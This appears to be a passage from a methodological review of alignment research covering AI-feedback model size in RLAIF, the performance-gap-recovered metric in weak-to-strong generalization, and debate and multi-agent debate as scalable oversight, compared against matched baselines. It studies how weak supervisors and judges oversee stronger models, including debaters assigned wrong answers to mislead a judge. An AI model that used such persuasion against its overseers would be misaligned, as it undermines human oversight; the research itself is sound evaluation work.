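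The method description gives the type of feedback model used for smaller models but not its size. If one large feedback model judged answers for every model, the smallest models received the most extra capability. If each feedback model matched the size of the model being trained, the quality of the feedback also rose with size. Either arrangement would affect the trend, much as the matched preference models did in the red-teaming study by Ganguli and colleagues.

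The human and AI feedback also followed different instructions. When Anthropic collected the human feedback, it asked workers only to choose the more harmless answer, and they often rewarded evasive replies. In the final test, it told raters to prefer a reasoned refusal to an evasive one if both were equally harmless. Models trained on the older human feedback were therefore at a disadvantage for reasons unrelated to whether the feedback came from people or an AI model.

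### Newer tests of feedback-model size

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) used Qwen3 feedback models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to train Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters in creative writing. Some feedback models gave a verdict immediately, while others reasoned first. When the model in training had 4 billion parameters, larger feedback models that gave immediate verdicts trained it to write better, and the benefit continued when the feedback model had more than 4 billion parameters. The pattern was less regular for feedback models that reasoned first.

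But all these feedback models were trained on the judgements of a 32-billion-parameter model, which also scored the trained writing models. A larger feedback model may have done better partly because it matched that model's judgements more closely. The 32-billion-parameter model agreed with preferences inferred from Reddit votes on 79% of held-out pairs of stories, but people wrote those stories, so the figure doesn't show how well it judges stories from the trained models. A limited follow-up with a different AI evaluator was inconclusive.

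Raychev and colleagues also found that a more accurate judge is not always a better source of feedback. Models that reasoned before judging were more accurate at every size, yet the writers trained on their feedback were worse in seven of eight matched comparisons. The judges that reasoned had also been trained differently from those that didn't, so the reasoning itself may not be the cause. Lee and colleagues had similarly found that a reward model with 74.2% accuracy led to better summaries than one with 77.9%. Researchers therefore can't remove the effect of size just by choosing two feedback models with equal accuracy.

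Other studies differ on how much the feedback model's size matters. In *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* (2024), a 7-billion-parameter model for images and text improved when it learned from its own judgements, but a 34-billion-parameter feedback model brought more consistent gains. *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (2024) found that weak, moderate and strong feedback models were almost equally useful for training a 1.3-billion-parameter model.

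Training the feedback model for its task may make its size less important. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) reports that average agreement with human preferences rose only from 62.5% to 65.7% as trained Qwen2.5 feedback models grew from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Among the PaLM 2 feedback models, which had no such training, agreement on summaries differed by 15 points. The comparison is rough because Lee and colleagues tested the PaLM 2 models only on pairs of summaries where people were confident in their preference.

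A feedback method can also have less to improve when the feedback model is stronger. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) tested ways of improving an AI judge with written comments from an "expert", played by another language model. Adding the comments to the judge's prompt helped when the judge was Qwen3-8B, but with the stronger Haiku 4.5 it generally did no better than an ordinary prompt without them.

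There is now good evidence that RLAIF can work without a larger feedback model, and fairly good evidence that a larger one often helps. It is still unclear how much of AI feedback's advantage over human feedback on harmlessness comes from the feedback model's size, because none of these experiments varied both the source of the feedback and the size of the feedback model on a safety test.

### An experiment that separates source from size

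Such an experiment needs feedback from people, from an AI model the same size as the model being trained, and from a larger AI model. For each source, researchers train one copy of the starting model on the source's preferences and another on the source's own answers to the same prompts. The safety scores below are invented, and the starting model scores 60.

| Source | SFT on the source's answers | Training on the source's preferences |
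|---|---|---|
| People | 66 | 72 |
| AI model of the same size | 61 | 70 |
| Larger AI model | 77 | 78 |

Someone who compared only the larger model's feedback with human feedback would report that AI feedback is 6 points better. The middle row splits that difference into two parts:

78 − 72 = (70 − 72) + (78 − 70) = −2 + 8

Replacing human feedback with feedback from an AI model the same size as the one being trained lowers the score by 2 points, and making the feedback model larger then raises it by 8. A developer training its largest model has no larger model to provide feedback, so it would do better with human feedback.

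The SFT column shows how much of the gain distillation could explain. Training on the larger model's preferences scores only 1 point higher than SFT on its answers, so imitation could have produced nearly all of the 18-point gain over the starting model. Training on human preferences scores 6 points higher than SFT on human answers, the kind of difference Sharma and colleagues expected. SFT on answers from a model of the same size should change little, and a large gain there would suggest that the extra training itself helped.

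The comparison works only if the larger model influences the results solely through its feedback. The starting model should write both answers in every pair, and the answers used for its SFT should come from none of the three feedback sources. People and AI models should follow the same written instructions. The researchers should tune all six copies equally, and the final evaluation should be done by people who gave no feedback or by an AI model unrelated to the feedback models.

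Researchers also have to decide whether to compare AI and human feedback using the same number of judgements or the same budget. Lee and colleagues estimated in 2023 that one comparison cost about $0.06 from an AI model and $0.67 from a person, so the same budget would have bought about 11 times as many AI judgements. Using the same number is better for isolating the effect of where the feedback comes from, but a developer choosing between AI and human feedback would find a comparison at equal budgets more useful.

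The −2 in the example can't be the effect of the source alone, because people have no model size and may know things that the AI model does not. The size effect is easier to interpret, but it may be small. If it is 3 points, the same as the unadjusted difference between the two feedback models for summaries, a pass/fail safety test with scores near 70% would need about 1,900 questions for the difference to equal two standard errors. The researchers would also need to repeat the training with different random starting points.

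## Performance gap recovered and the choice of endpoints

The most capable model has no larger one to learn from, and if AI systems come to outperform people at tasks such as writing and checking large programs, their human supervisors will be weaker than they are. Researchers can't test this situation directly yet, so as a stand-in they train a stronger model on labels from a weaker one. This setup is called weak-to-strong generalization. It is usually measured by performance gap recovered (PGR), the share of the gap between a floor score and a ceiling score that a method closes.

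PGR depends heavily on which two scores a researcher chooses as endpoints. This is true even though the metric looks well suited to separating a technique's effect from a model's capability, because its ceiling comes from the same strong model that the technique trains.

### The weak-to-strong experiment

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced the setup at OpenAI. They used base models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which had roughly ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. For each task and pair of models, they followed three steps:

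1. They fine-tuned the small model on correct answers to make the weak supervisor. Its test score is the floor. They then had it label a fresh set of examples, which it did with some mistakes.
2. They fine-tuned the large model on those labels to make the student.
3. They fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct answers. Its test score is the ceiling, an estimate of how well the large model can do the task.

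The student's score, called "method" here, then goes into the formula:

PGR = (method − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 (or 100%) means it did as well as if it had trained on correct answers. Values below 0 and above 1 are possible.

The student could learn to copy its supervisor, including its mistakes, which would give a PGR of 0. Burns and colleagues hoped that the large model already understood the task from pretraining, so that even flawed labels could bring out that understanding. They tested this on 22 language tasks converted to yes/no questions, on chess puzzles, and on reward modelling with people's preferences between ChatGPT answers.

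| Task | PGR with ordinary fine-tuning | PGR as the student gets larger | What improved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language tasks | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students | Rises | A confidence loss |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, above 40% for some pairs close in size | Falls | Passing labels up through models of intermediate size |
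| Reward modelling | Usually about 10%, almost never above 20% | Roughly flat | Extra training on the text of the answers |

The confidence loss is an extra term in the training objective that reinforces the student's own predictions, even where they contradict the supervisor. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the median performance gap recovered (PGR) on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. For smaller students, training with it did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning.

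Reward modelling, the task closest to alignment training, had the worst results. Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work. They added that even these results might be too optimistic, partly because their large models were bad at imitating a small model's mistakes, whereas future models may be very good at imitating people's. When they made imitation trivial by putting the supervisor's label in the prompt, average PGR on the language tasks fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 with ordinary fine-tuning, and from around 0.8 to 0.05 with the confidence loss.

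The models are long out of date, but researchers still use performance gap recovered, for example in Anthropic's 2026 experiments with automated researchers. Studies of debate between AI models use related measures.

### What the ratio controls for

Suppose a weak supervisor scores 60, the student 66 and the ceiling model 80, so PGR is 6/20, or 0.30. With a more capable strong model, the student's score rises to 69 and the ceiling to 90, so PGR is 9/30, still 0.30. The student gained 3 points because the model was more capable, and the unchanged PGR correctly indicates that the method did not improve.

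In a side experiment on image classification, Burns and colleagues found that the student with the larger gain in accuracy can have the lower performance gap recovered (PGR). The supervisor was AlexNet, a 2012 model, which scored 56.6%. One student reached 60.7% with a ceiling of 63.7%, and a more capable one reached 64.2% with a ceiling of 74.9%. The more capable student gained more over the supervisor (7.6 points against 4.1), but its PGR was lower (42% against 58%) because it fell further short of its ceiling.

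However, the top of the fraction isn't a technique effect. It subtracts a small model's score from a large model's, so it also includes whatever the large model would have done better anyway. A single PGR therefore can't show how much the method contributed. Comparing two methods, A and B, with the same supervisor, student model and ceiling solves this problem, because the weak score cancels:

PGR(A) − PGR(B) = (A − B) / (ceiling − weak)

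Ordinary fine-tuning on the weak labels then serves as the matched baseline, and dividing by the gap only changes the units. The rise from about 25% to nearly 80% is such a comparison, so it is better evidence that the confidence loss helps than the 80% alone.

PGR also does not measure how reliable the student is. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) trained the same 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with two different supervisors on SciQ, a set of science questions. The ceiling was 93.4% both times.

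| Supervisor | Supervisor's accuracy | Student's accuracy | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 64.7% | 77.9% | 46% |
| Qwen-1.8B | 83.8% | 88.1% | 45% |

The two PGRs are almost equal, but the first student gets 22% of the questions wrong and the second 12%. If the task were to spot dangerous requests, a developer would care a great deal about that difference.

### Moving the floor and the ceiling

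In the invented example, the student always scores 66, but its PGR changes with the endpoints:

| Floor | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor, 60 | Well-tuned strong model, 80 | 6/20 = 0.30 |
| Weak supervisor, 60 | Poorly tuned strong model, 70 | 6/10 = 0.60 |
| Strong model before any fine-tuning, 64 | Well-tuned strong model, 80 | 2/16 = 0.125 |
| Strong model before any fine-tuning, 64 | Poorly tuned strong model, 70 | 2/6 = 0.33 |

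Poor tuning of the ceiling model doubles PGR without any change in the student, and this can easily happen by accident when tuning effort is unequal. In the last row, the effects of the low ceiling and the high floor nearly cancel out, so a plausible PGR does not prove that the endpoints are right.

The ceiling can also be too low because the method includes extra training that would help any model. In the reward-modelling experiment, Burns and colleagues first trained the student on the text of the answers, without showing it which ones people preferred. This also helped models later trained on the correct preferences, so the researchers gave the ceiling model the same extra training. PGR still rose by about 10 to 20 points.

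Suppose that extra training raises the student in the example from 66 to 70 and the ceiling from 80 to 84. PGR would appear to rise from 0.30 to 0.50 if it were calculated with the old ceiling, but it is 0.42 with the new one. It is lower because some of the student's gain was a general improvement unrelated to learning from weak labels.

The usual floor, the supervisor's score, can be too easy to beat. The GPT-4 models had seen chess games during pretraining and could attempt the puzzles without fine-tuning. Some students with much weaker supervisors scored lower than the same model did without fine-tuning. Such a student can still have a positive PGR if it beats its supervisor, even though training on the weak labels made it worse. Its PGR would be negative if the floor were the model's score before fine-tuning.

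An untrained model's score depends on how researchers test it. On many of the seven language tasks that Burns and colleagues examined, putting five correct worked examples in the prompt brought the largest models' scores close to those from fine-tuning. The number of attempts allowed per task can also change whether training appears to help. In *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, Strozzi (2026) repeatedly trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on its own correct solutions to small programming tasks. The trained model solved more tasks than the base model when each had 8 attempts per task, but the base model solved more when each had 64.

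Correct answers can also leak into the student's score. On the language tasks, stopping training when the student's true accuracy peaked gave a PGR 15 points higher than training to the end, and 10 points higher than choosing the stopping point with weak labels. Burns and colleagues called stopping at the true peak "cheating", because supervisors of a superhuman model would have no correct answers to check against. They had also checked their methods against correct answers many times during development, although they kept GPT-4 and about half the language tasks out of those checks.

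### Small gaps and large errors

Each of the three scores in PGR has its own error, and dividing by the gap magnifies all of them. If the errors are independent, with standard errors s(method), s(weak) and s(ceiling), the standard error of PGR is approximately:

√[ s(method)² + (1 − PGR)² × s(weak)² + PGR² × s(ceiling)² ] / (ceiling − weak)

With 500 test questions, each score in the example has a standard error of about 2 points. The standard error is then about 0.13 for the PGR of 0.30 and about 0.25 for the PGR of 0.60 from the poorly tuned ceiling. Testing all three models on the same questions usually reduces these errors.

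In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) reported PGRs above 100% in an experiment with a small gap. The supervisor was a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek chat model and the student a 67-billion-parameter DeepSeek base model. The researchers asked the supervisor each mathematics question ten times and kept the questions on which its answers mostly agreed. They trained the student on those questions and had it answer the discarded ones. They then trained the strong model again on both sets, keeping only the student's more consistent answers for the second.

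On a 500-question version of the MATH benchmark, the full method raised accuracy from 16.8% with ordinary fine-tuning to 21.8%, and PGR from 66% to 127%. These figures imply that the weak model scored 11.4% and the ceiling model 19.6%. Because the gap between them is only 8.2 points, one point of accuracy changes PGR by about 12 points. The method's second stage added 7 points of PGR over the first, which amounts to three more correct answers.

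By the formula above, the PGR of 127% has a standard error of about 36 points, so it is statistically indistinguishable from 100%. The evidence for an accuracy gain over ordinary fine-tuning is stronger, since that gain is about two standard errors. On GSM8K, a set of easier mathematics problems, the same pair of models gained more accuracy (10.6 points instead of 5) but less PGR (39 points instead of 61), because the performance gap was more than three times as wide.

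If a PGR above 100% isn't due to chance, the strong model could do better than the ceiling. Here, that may be partly because Shi and colleagues used a finished chat model as the supervisor instead of fine-tuning a small model themselves. Its answers may have passed on some benefits of its developer's training that the ceiling model never received.

The formula gives meaningless values when the weak model outscores the ceiling model. In *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment*, Guo and Yang (2024) used Mistral-7B to supervise the slightly larger Llama3-8B. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a text, the supervisor scored 89.4% and the ceiling model 89.1%. One student scored 90.0%, better than both, but the formula would give it a PGR of −200%. Another scored 86.6%, worse than both, and its PGR would be about +930%. Guo and Yang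 treated PGR as invalid in such cases and left the entries blank.

Even when the gap has the right sign, very different results can have the same PGR. Two students in one study had PGRs of about −2.4. One was 2.4 points less accurate than its supervisor on mathematics problems, where the gap was 1 point. The other was 18.5 points less accurate than its supervisor on a test of moral judgement, where the gap was 7.5 points.

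*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a study of reward models, reported some of the most extreme PGRs, ranging from below −1,000% to above 1,000%. In one case, a Qwen3 supervisor with 1.7 billion parameters scored 71.05% and the 8-billion-parameter ceiling model scored 71.31%, a gap of 0.26 points. Each score had a standard deviation of about 0.7 points across training runs with different random seeds. With three runs of each model, the researchers couldn't be confident that the ceiling model was better than the supervisor, so they couldn't reliably measure what fraction of the gap a technique had recovered.

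### Averaging across tasks

Averaging PGR over several tasks can hide this problem or make it worse. The scores below are for Qwen3 students that Le and colleagues trained with ordinary fine-tuning on three datasets about helpfulness:

| Dataset | Weak | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 75.74 | 72.68 | 79.23 | −88% |
| Anthropic Helpful | 71.05 | 71.50 | 71.31 | 173% |
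| UltraFeedback | 76.97 | 76.56 | 77.43 | −89% |

The mean of the three PGRs is −1%, as if the students had matched their supervisors. Dividing the total gain by the total gap gives −3.02/4.21, or −72%. The two figures differ so much because of Anthropic Helpful, where a gain of less than half a point produces a PGR of 173%, which cancels out the other two results in the mean.

Dividing total gain by total gap weights each task's PGR by the size of its gap. Tasks with almost no gap then have little influence, which is usually desirable, but a single task with a very wide gap can dominate. The median, which Burns and colleagues used for their 22 language tasks, is less sensitive to extreme values, but it can hide tasks on which a method makes results worse, as the confidence loss did on some of their datasets.

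Leaving out tasks with an undefined PGR also biases an average. In Guo and Yang's study, the largest loss from ordinary fine-tuning was on the moral judgement test with Mistral-7B as the supervisor, where accuracy fell from 89.4% to 66.9%. Because the supervisor scored above the ceiling, this result has no PGR and would be missing from any average PGR, although the loss is clear from the accuracy scores.

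### Comparing with direct training

PGR doesn't show whether training on weak labels was a sensible use of the available data. The weak supervisor needs correct labels to train on, and a developer could train the strong model on them directly. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025) therefore also uses an outperforming ratio, which compares the strong model trained on weak labels with one fine-tuned on the same correct labels as the supervisor.

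If a strong model trained directly on the supervisor's training labels scores 75, the student's 66 is a poor result for a developer who has those labels, even though its PGR is 0.30. On the language tasks, Burns and colleagues trained the supervisor on half of each dataset and had it label the other half. A strong model trained directly on the first half would probably have come close to the ceiling. That comparison matters less for their purpose, because they used the correct answers only to create a supervisor that could stand in for people.

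Dong and colleagues also explain mathematically how a student can beat both its supervisor and direct training. They model fine-tuning as a regression in which each model relies on a limited number of independent features. When the supervisor learns from n noisy labels, its error from that noise is proportional to w/n, where w is the number of features it uses. If the student uses s features, shares v of them with the supervisor and trains on N weak labels, its error is proportional to:

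v/n + (s/N) × (w − v)/n

The student inherits the supervisor's errors in the shared features, but errors in the other features act like random noise for the student and average out as N grows.

Suppose the supervisor uses 100 features, the student uses 50, they share 20, and there are 1,000 weak labels. The supervisor's error is then 100/n, and the student's is 20/n + 4/n = 24/n. A strong model trained directly on the n labels would have an error of 50/n, so the student does better than both. If the two models shared 45 features instead, the student's error would be about 48/n, almost no better than direct training. The formula ignores errors caused by features that are inadequate for the task. But it suggests that PGR depends partly on how different the two models are, so a method's result with one pair may not carry over to another.

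### Measuring progress towards a perfect score

Another option is to replace the ceiling model with a perfect score. Strozzi calls the result headroom closed:

headroom closed = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

The share of headroom closed is the share of remaining failures that the training removed. Like log-odds, it allows for different starting scores, and Strozzi used it to compare types of programming task that started from different success rates. He also included a comparison type that started low, as a further check. In the first round of self-training, the share of easier tasks that the model could solve within eight attempts rose by 6.4 points from about 47%, which closed 12% of the headroom.

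In the invented example, the student closes 2/36, or about 6%, of the headroom above the untrained strong model. The "before" and "after" scores come from the same model, so the numerator is closer to the technique's real effect than the numerator of PGR is. This measure also doesn't require a ceiling model, which could be badly tuned, and its denominator becomes very small only when the starting score is nearly perfect.

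Headroom closed measures progress toward a perfect score, which may be out of reach. People often disagree about which of two answers is better, so a reward model that scores 75% may be close to the best possible. The measure can't separate failures that better supervision would fix from those that would remain even with perfect supervision.

### Splitting the remaining gap

Le and colleagues were interested in what happens when a reward model meets a different kind of data from the data it trained on. They used three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness, trained Llama and Qwen3 students on one dataset at a time and tested them on the other two in the same category. They then split each student's remaining gap into two parts:

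total gap = (target ceiling − source ceiling) + (source ceiling − student)

All three scores are measured on the new dataset. The target ceiling is the score of a strong model trained on correct labels from that dataset, and the source ceiling is the score of one trained on correct labels from the student's own dataset. The first bracket is transfer loss, which remains even when the labels are correct. The second is weak-supervision loss, the additional loss from using a weak model's labels.

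| Method | Transfer loss | Weak-supervision loss | Total gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 5.22 | 1.15 | 6.37 |
| Confidence loss | 5.22 | 1.05 | 6.27 |
| SEAM | 5.22 | 2.83 | 8.05 |
| ANCHOR | 5.22 | 0.23 | 5.45 |

The figures are percentage points of accuracy, averaged over 24 combinations of model family, training dataset and test dataset. In SEAM, the strong model writes reasons for each choice and the weak model makes the final decision. ANCHOR, the researchers' own method, keeps the student's internal activity close to that of the original pretrained model during training.

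With ordinary fine-tuning, replacing the weak labels with correct ones from the same dataset would remove only 1.15 points of the 6.37-point gap. Better weak-to-strong methods could therefore do little about most of the gap. Some of the transfer loss may be impossible for any method to remove, because the datasets differ in their labelling rules as well as their prompts and answers, and so may disagree about which answer is better.

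Results also vary widely around the averages. When the Llama student was trained on HelpSteer3 with ordinary fine-tuning and tested on Anthropic Helpful, its total gap was 18.2 points, of which 11.7 were transfer loss and 6.6 weak-supervision loss. ANCHOR eliminated the weak-supervision loss, scoring 61.15% against 60.98% for the source ceiling. But with a Qwen3 student and the same two datasets, ANCHOR scored 2.6 points below its weak supervisor.

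### Which endpoints answer which question

The Llama result also shows why a PGR means little without its endpoints. On Anthropic Helpful, the weak supervisor scored 52.96% and the target ceiling was 72.64%. ANCHOR's PGR is 102% with the source ceiling and 42% with the target ceiling. The first figure shows that weak labels were as good as correct labels from the same dataset. The second shows that the reward model still fell far short of what correct labels for the new data would have achieved.

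| Question | Compare the student with | Ceiling, if any |
|---|---|---|
| How much of the strong model's ability did the weak labels bring out? | The weak supervisor | The same strong model trained on correct labels, with equal tuning and the same extra training |
| Did training on weak labels help the strong model? | The same model before fine-tuning, with a good prompt and the same number of attempts | None needed |
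| Is a new method better than ordinary fine-tuning? | The same strong model after ordinary fine-tuning on the same weak labels | None needed |
| Was training a weak supervisor a good use of the correct labels? | The strong model trained directly on those labels | None needed |
| How much does performance suffer on a new kind of data? | – | One strong model trained on correct labels from the old data and one on correct labels from the new |
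| How many of the original failures remain? | The same model before fine-tuning | A perfect score |

For the second, third and fourth questions, the difference in points is enough. Dividing that difference by a gap adds the errors of two more scores, so it is worth doing only when researchers need to compare results across tasks or models with different amounts of room to improve.

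## Debate and self-correction at equal information and inference compute

Some alignment techniques change how a model answers a question without changing its training. Two copies of a model may debate in front of a judge, several copies may revise their answers after reading each other's, or one copy may criticize its own answer and try again. These techniques often score higher than one direct answer, but they also use more inference compute, the computing a model does while answering. If three copies answer a question and then revise twice, they make nine model calls instead of one, and the later calls include earlier answers as input. According to *iMAD* (2025), most debate systems use three to five times as many tokens as a single model.

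A debate may also give the judge facts the baseline lacked, or bring in a more capable model. Any of these advantages can raise accuracy even if the arguing contributes nothing. A matched baseline therefore needs the same information and inference compute as the technique.

### Debating a story the judge can't read

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a form of scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Two equally capable models argue for opposite answers, and a weaker judge decides between them. The proposal depends on the truth being easier to defend than a lie.

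*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested this on questions about science-fiction stories, typically 7,000 tokens long. The debaters could read the story, but the judge could not. Each question had two answers, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one. The debaters argued for three rounds, in up to 150 words per round, and a program marked which of their quotes came from the story. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a model that had not seen the story picked the most persuasive.

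The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge can ask it questions. They ran consultancy for both the right and the wrong answer, so the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time.

| What the judge had | Accuracy of model judge | Accuracy of human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only | 48% | 60% |
| One consultant | 54% | 78% |
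| Debate | 76% | 88% |
| The whole story | 92.5% | At least 89% (estimate) |

Debate added 28 points over answering with no help, for both kinds of judge. For the model judge, that is a performance gap recovered (PGR) of about 60%, with its score when given the whole story as the ceiling. But a judge who knows nothing about a story will benefit from almost any genuine passage, so the 28 points include the value of the quotes as well as the debate.

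Khan and colleagues tested the arguments and the quotes separately. Model judges were less accurate with only the arguments than with full debate, and more accurate with only the quotes. Adding arguments to the quotes therefore lowered accuracy, apparently because the arguments helped the debater with the wrong answer more. Competition may still have been useful, since each debater had a reason to find passages that hurt the other's case. Measuring that benefit would require another baseline, in which one model picks the same number of words from the story and tries to be fair to both answers. If judges scored 72% with those passages, for example, only 4 points of debate's 28-point gain would come from having two opponents.

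Consultancy is a closer match to debate than a judge with no help. Like the debaters, the consultant could read the story, and Khan and colleagues let it write 300 words per round so that both transcripts had the same 900-word limit. They introduced this rule partway through their tests with people to rule out longer transcripts as the reason debate was winning, and debate still won. Compute was not equal, because the two debaters produced 96 draft arguments per question and the consultant produced 48. However, judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive but less accurate as consultants did, so more drafts would probably not have helped consultancy.

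The advantage disappeared when Khan and colleagues removed the hidden story. With GPT-4 as both debater and judge, debate did worse than the best single-model method on nine of ten tests. Claude 2, a weaker judge, also gained nothing from GPT-4's debates on general-knowledge questions. The researchers suggested that a judge with the same information as the debaters can ignore the debate and rely on its own knowledge, and that Claude 2 was not good enough at weighing arguments.

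### How the baseline changes the verdict

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) reports a broader test with nine tasks and four judges. The debaters were copies of Gemini Pro 1.5. Gemma 7B was the weakest judge, GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 were roughly equal, and Gemini Pro 1.5 was the strongest. Three of the tasks had an article that only the debaters could read, while the judge had access to all the task material in the other six.

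| Baseline | Tasks with a hidden article | Text tasks with nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| One consultant | Debate better, except possibly with the weakest judge | Debate better |
| Judge answers alone, without the article | Debate better for three judges, no better for the weakest | Debate better for one judge, no clear difference for one, worse for two |
| Judge answers alone, with the article | Debate worse for every judge | – |

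As Kenton and colleagues acknowledge, consultancy is probably a weak baseline because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. On questions with images, judges with a consultant did significantly worse than judges with no help. The first row alone is therefore not enough to conclude that debate helps in general.

When nothing was hidden from the judges, only GPT-3.5 did better with debate than answering alone (p = 0.037). This is weak evidence, because testing four judges makes it more likely that at least one will appear to benefit by chance. Kenton and colleagues considered GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 the most informative judges, since Gemini Pro 1.5 was no weaker than the debaters and Gemma was probably too weak to learn much from them. Even for those two, they found little or no benefit.

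Most of the extra compute also seems to have had no benefit. Cutting the debates from three rounds to one had no significant effect on accuracy, and neither did generating one draft of each argument instead of four. Khan and colleagues had likewise found that model judges did best after one or two rounds.

In another version of the test, the strong model argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. That answer was correct on 88% of questions with a hidden article, so a judge who always agreed would have scored 88% without exercising any oversight. Kenton and colleagues therefore separated the questions the strong model got right from those it got wrong. Judges did somewhat better with consultancy than with debate when the model was right, but much better with debate when it was wrong.

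An invented example shows why this matters:

| | Judge's accuracy when the strong model is right | Judge's accuracy when the strong model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 90% | 20% |
| Debate | 80% | 45% |

If the strong model is right 88% of the time, the judge scores about 82% with consultancy and 76% with debate. If it is right 60% of the time, the scores are 62% and 66%. A more capable strong model therefore changes which method scores higher, even though the methods are the same. Reporting both columns avoids this problem, and the second column matters most for oversight.

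Conversation with a single model can also be a stronger baseline than consultancy. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) found in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* that people who chatted with an unreliable assistant, which they called a trivial baseline strategy, did substantially better than the assistant alone or people without it. Debate should beat this baseline at equal reading time before anyone attributes a gain to the debate format.

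The evidence so far supports using debate rather than a consultant with an assigned answer, and using it to get information from models that can read something the judge can't. It doesn't support the broader claim that debate makes a judge more accurate when the judge and debaters have the same information. However, both studies used ready-made models, while the original proposal was to train debaters on the judge's decisions. Kenton and colleagues also suspect that ordinary training gives judges more practice at answering questions than at judging debates, which would put debate at a disadvantage.

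### Debate against majority voting

Researchers also use debate to improve a model's own answers, a method called multi-agent debate. Several copies of a model answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own. The final answer is usually the most common one, although some systems use a judge.

The natural control is self-consistency, in which the same model answers the question several times independently and the most common answer is used. Voting alone can raise accuracy. If each answer to a two-option question has a 70% chance of being right and the errors are independent, a majority of three is right 78% of the time and a majority of nine 90% of the time. Real gains are smaller because a model tends to repeat its mistakes, but a fair test of debate still has to subtract them from the improvement measured with debate.

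In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang, Chen and colleagues repeated an earlier debate experiment with three copies of GPT-3.5. They used all 1,319 mathematics problems in the GSM8K test set, rather than the 100 used originally.

| Responses per question | Majority voting | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 82.5% | – |
| 6 | 85.3% | 83.2% |
| 9 | 88.2% | 83.0% |

Debate looks more than 6 points better than a single response, which scored 76.7%. It also looks slightly better than voting over three responses, the baseline in the original experiment. But with six responses each, voting is 2.1 points better than debate, which could be due to chance. With nine each, voting is 5.2 points better, almost four standard errors if the two runs are independent. Matching the number of responses also favors debate, because the debating copies use extra compute to process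 each other's answers.

The prompt matters too. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?*, tested five debate methods on nine benchmarks with four models, allowing about six calls per question. These are their results for GPT-4o-mini with Society of Minds, the original multi-agent debate method, on a general-knowledge test and a mathematics test:

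| Method | MMLU (knowledge) | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 65.3% | 71.7% |
| One answer with step-by-step reasoning | 80.7% | 72.9% |
| Majority vote over step-by-step answers | 82.1% | 74.0% |
| Society of Minds | 74.7% | 75.4% |

On MMLU, debate scores 9 points higher than asking the question directly but 6 points lower than a single call that tells the model to think step by step. With GPT-4o-mini, debate methods outscored direct questioning in 34 of 45 comparisons, which agrees with the positive results in earlier papers. No debate method significantly outperformed step-by-step reasoning in more than 20% of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark.

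Debate did worse still against majority voting. With GPT-4o-mini, it scored higher in only 3 of 35 comparisons, two of them on MATH. On HumanEval, a programming test, one debate method scored 85.6%, compared with 78.1% for step-by-step reasoning. Simple voting is hard to use there because two correct programs are rarely identical, so a fair control would need some other way to choose among several attempts.

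Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2023) reached a similar conclusion in *Should we be going MAD?*, mainly with GPT-3.5 on seven datasets. Debate didn't reliably beat self-consistency or other methods that combine several answers. When the researchers chose each method's settings on other datasets of the same kind, self-consistency was one of the two best methods on medical questions. On non-medical questions, it was one of only two methods that did at least as well as a single model.

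However, Smit and colleagues improved one debate method, Multi-Persona, from worst to best on a set of medical exam questions. One of its two debaters normally has to disagree, even when the first answer is right. Telling that debater to agree 90% of the time raised accuracy by about 15 points on the subset they used for tuning. Similar instructions raised the accuracy of Society of Minds by about 5 points on the same subset and hardly affected a third method, ChatEval. On the full dataset, they changed only Multi-Persona, so part of its lead over Society of Minds may come from unequal tuning. High agreement lowered accuracy on arithmetic questions with counterintuitive answers, so the best setting depends on the task.

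Zhang and colleagues found that all the debate methods they considered improved when each agent could draw on several models instead of one. But a second model can add knowledge that the first lacks, as a larger feedback model can in RLAIF, so the controls should include a majority vote over the same mix of models and the best of those models alone.

*When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu et al., 2025) attributes debate's failures to the incentives in current methods. Models that compete produce misleading arguments, and models that seek agreement drop useful objections too early. The paper's cooperative version did better than earlier debate methods at tasks such as finding errors. But those earlier methods often lose to voting, so beating them is not enough to show that debate is worth the compute it uses.

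*Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), a review of 141 studies, concludes that researchers have settled on a few common designs by convention rather than systematic comparison. It leaves benchmarking that accounts for cost to future work.

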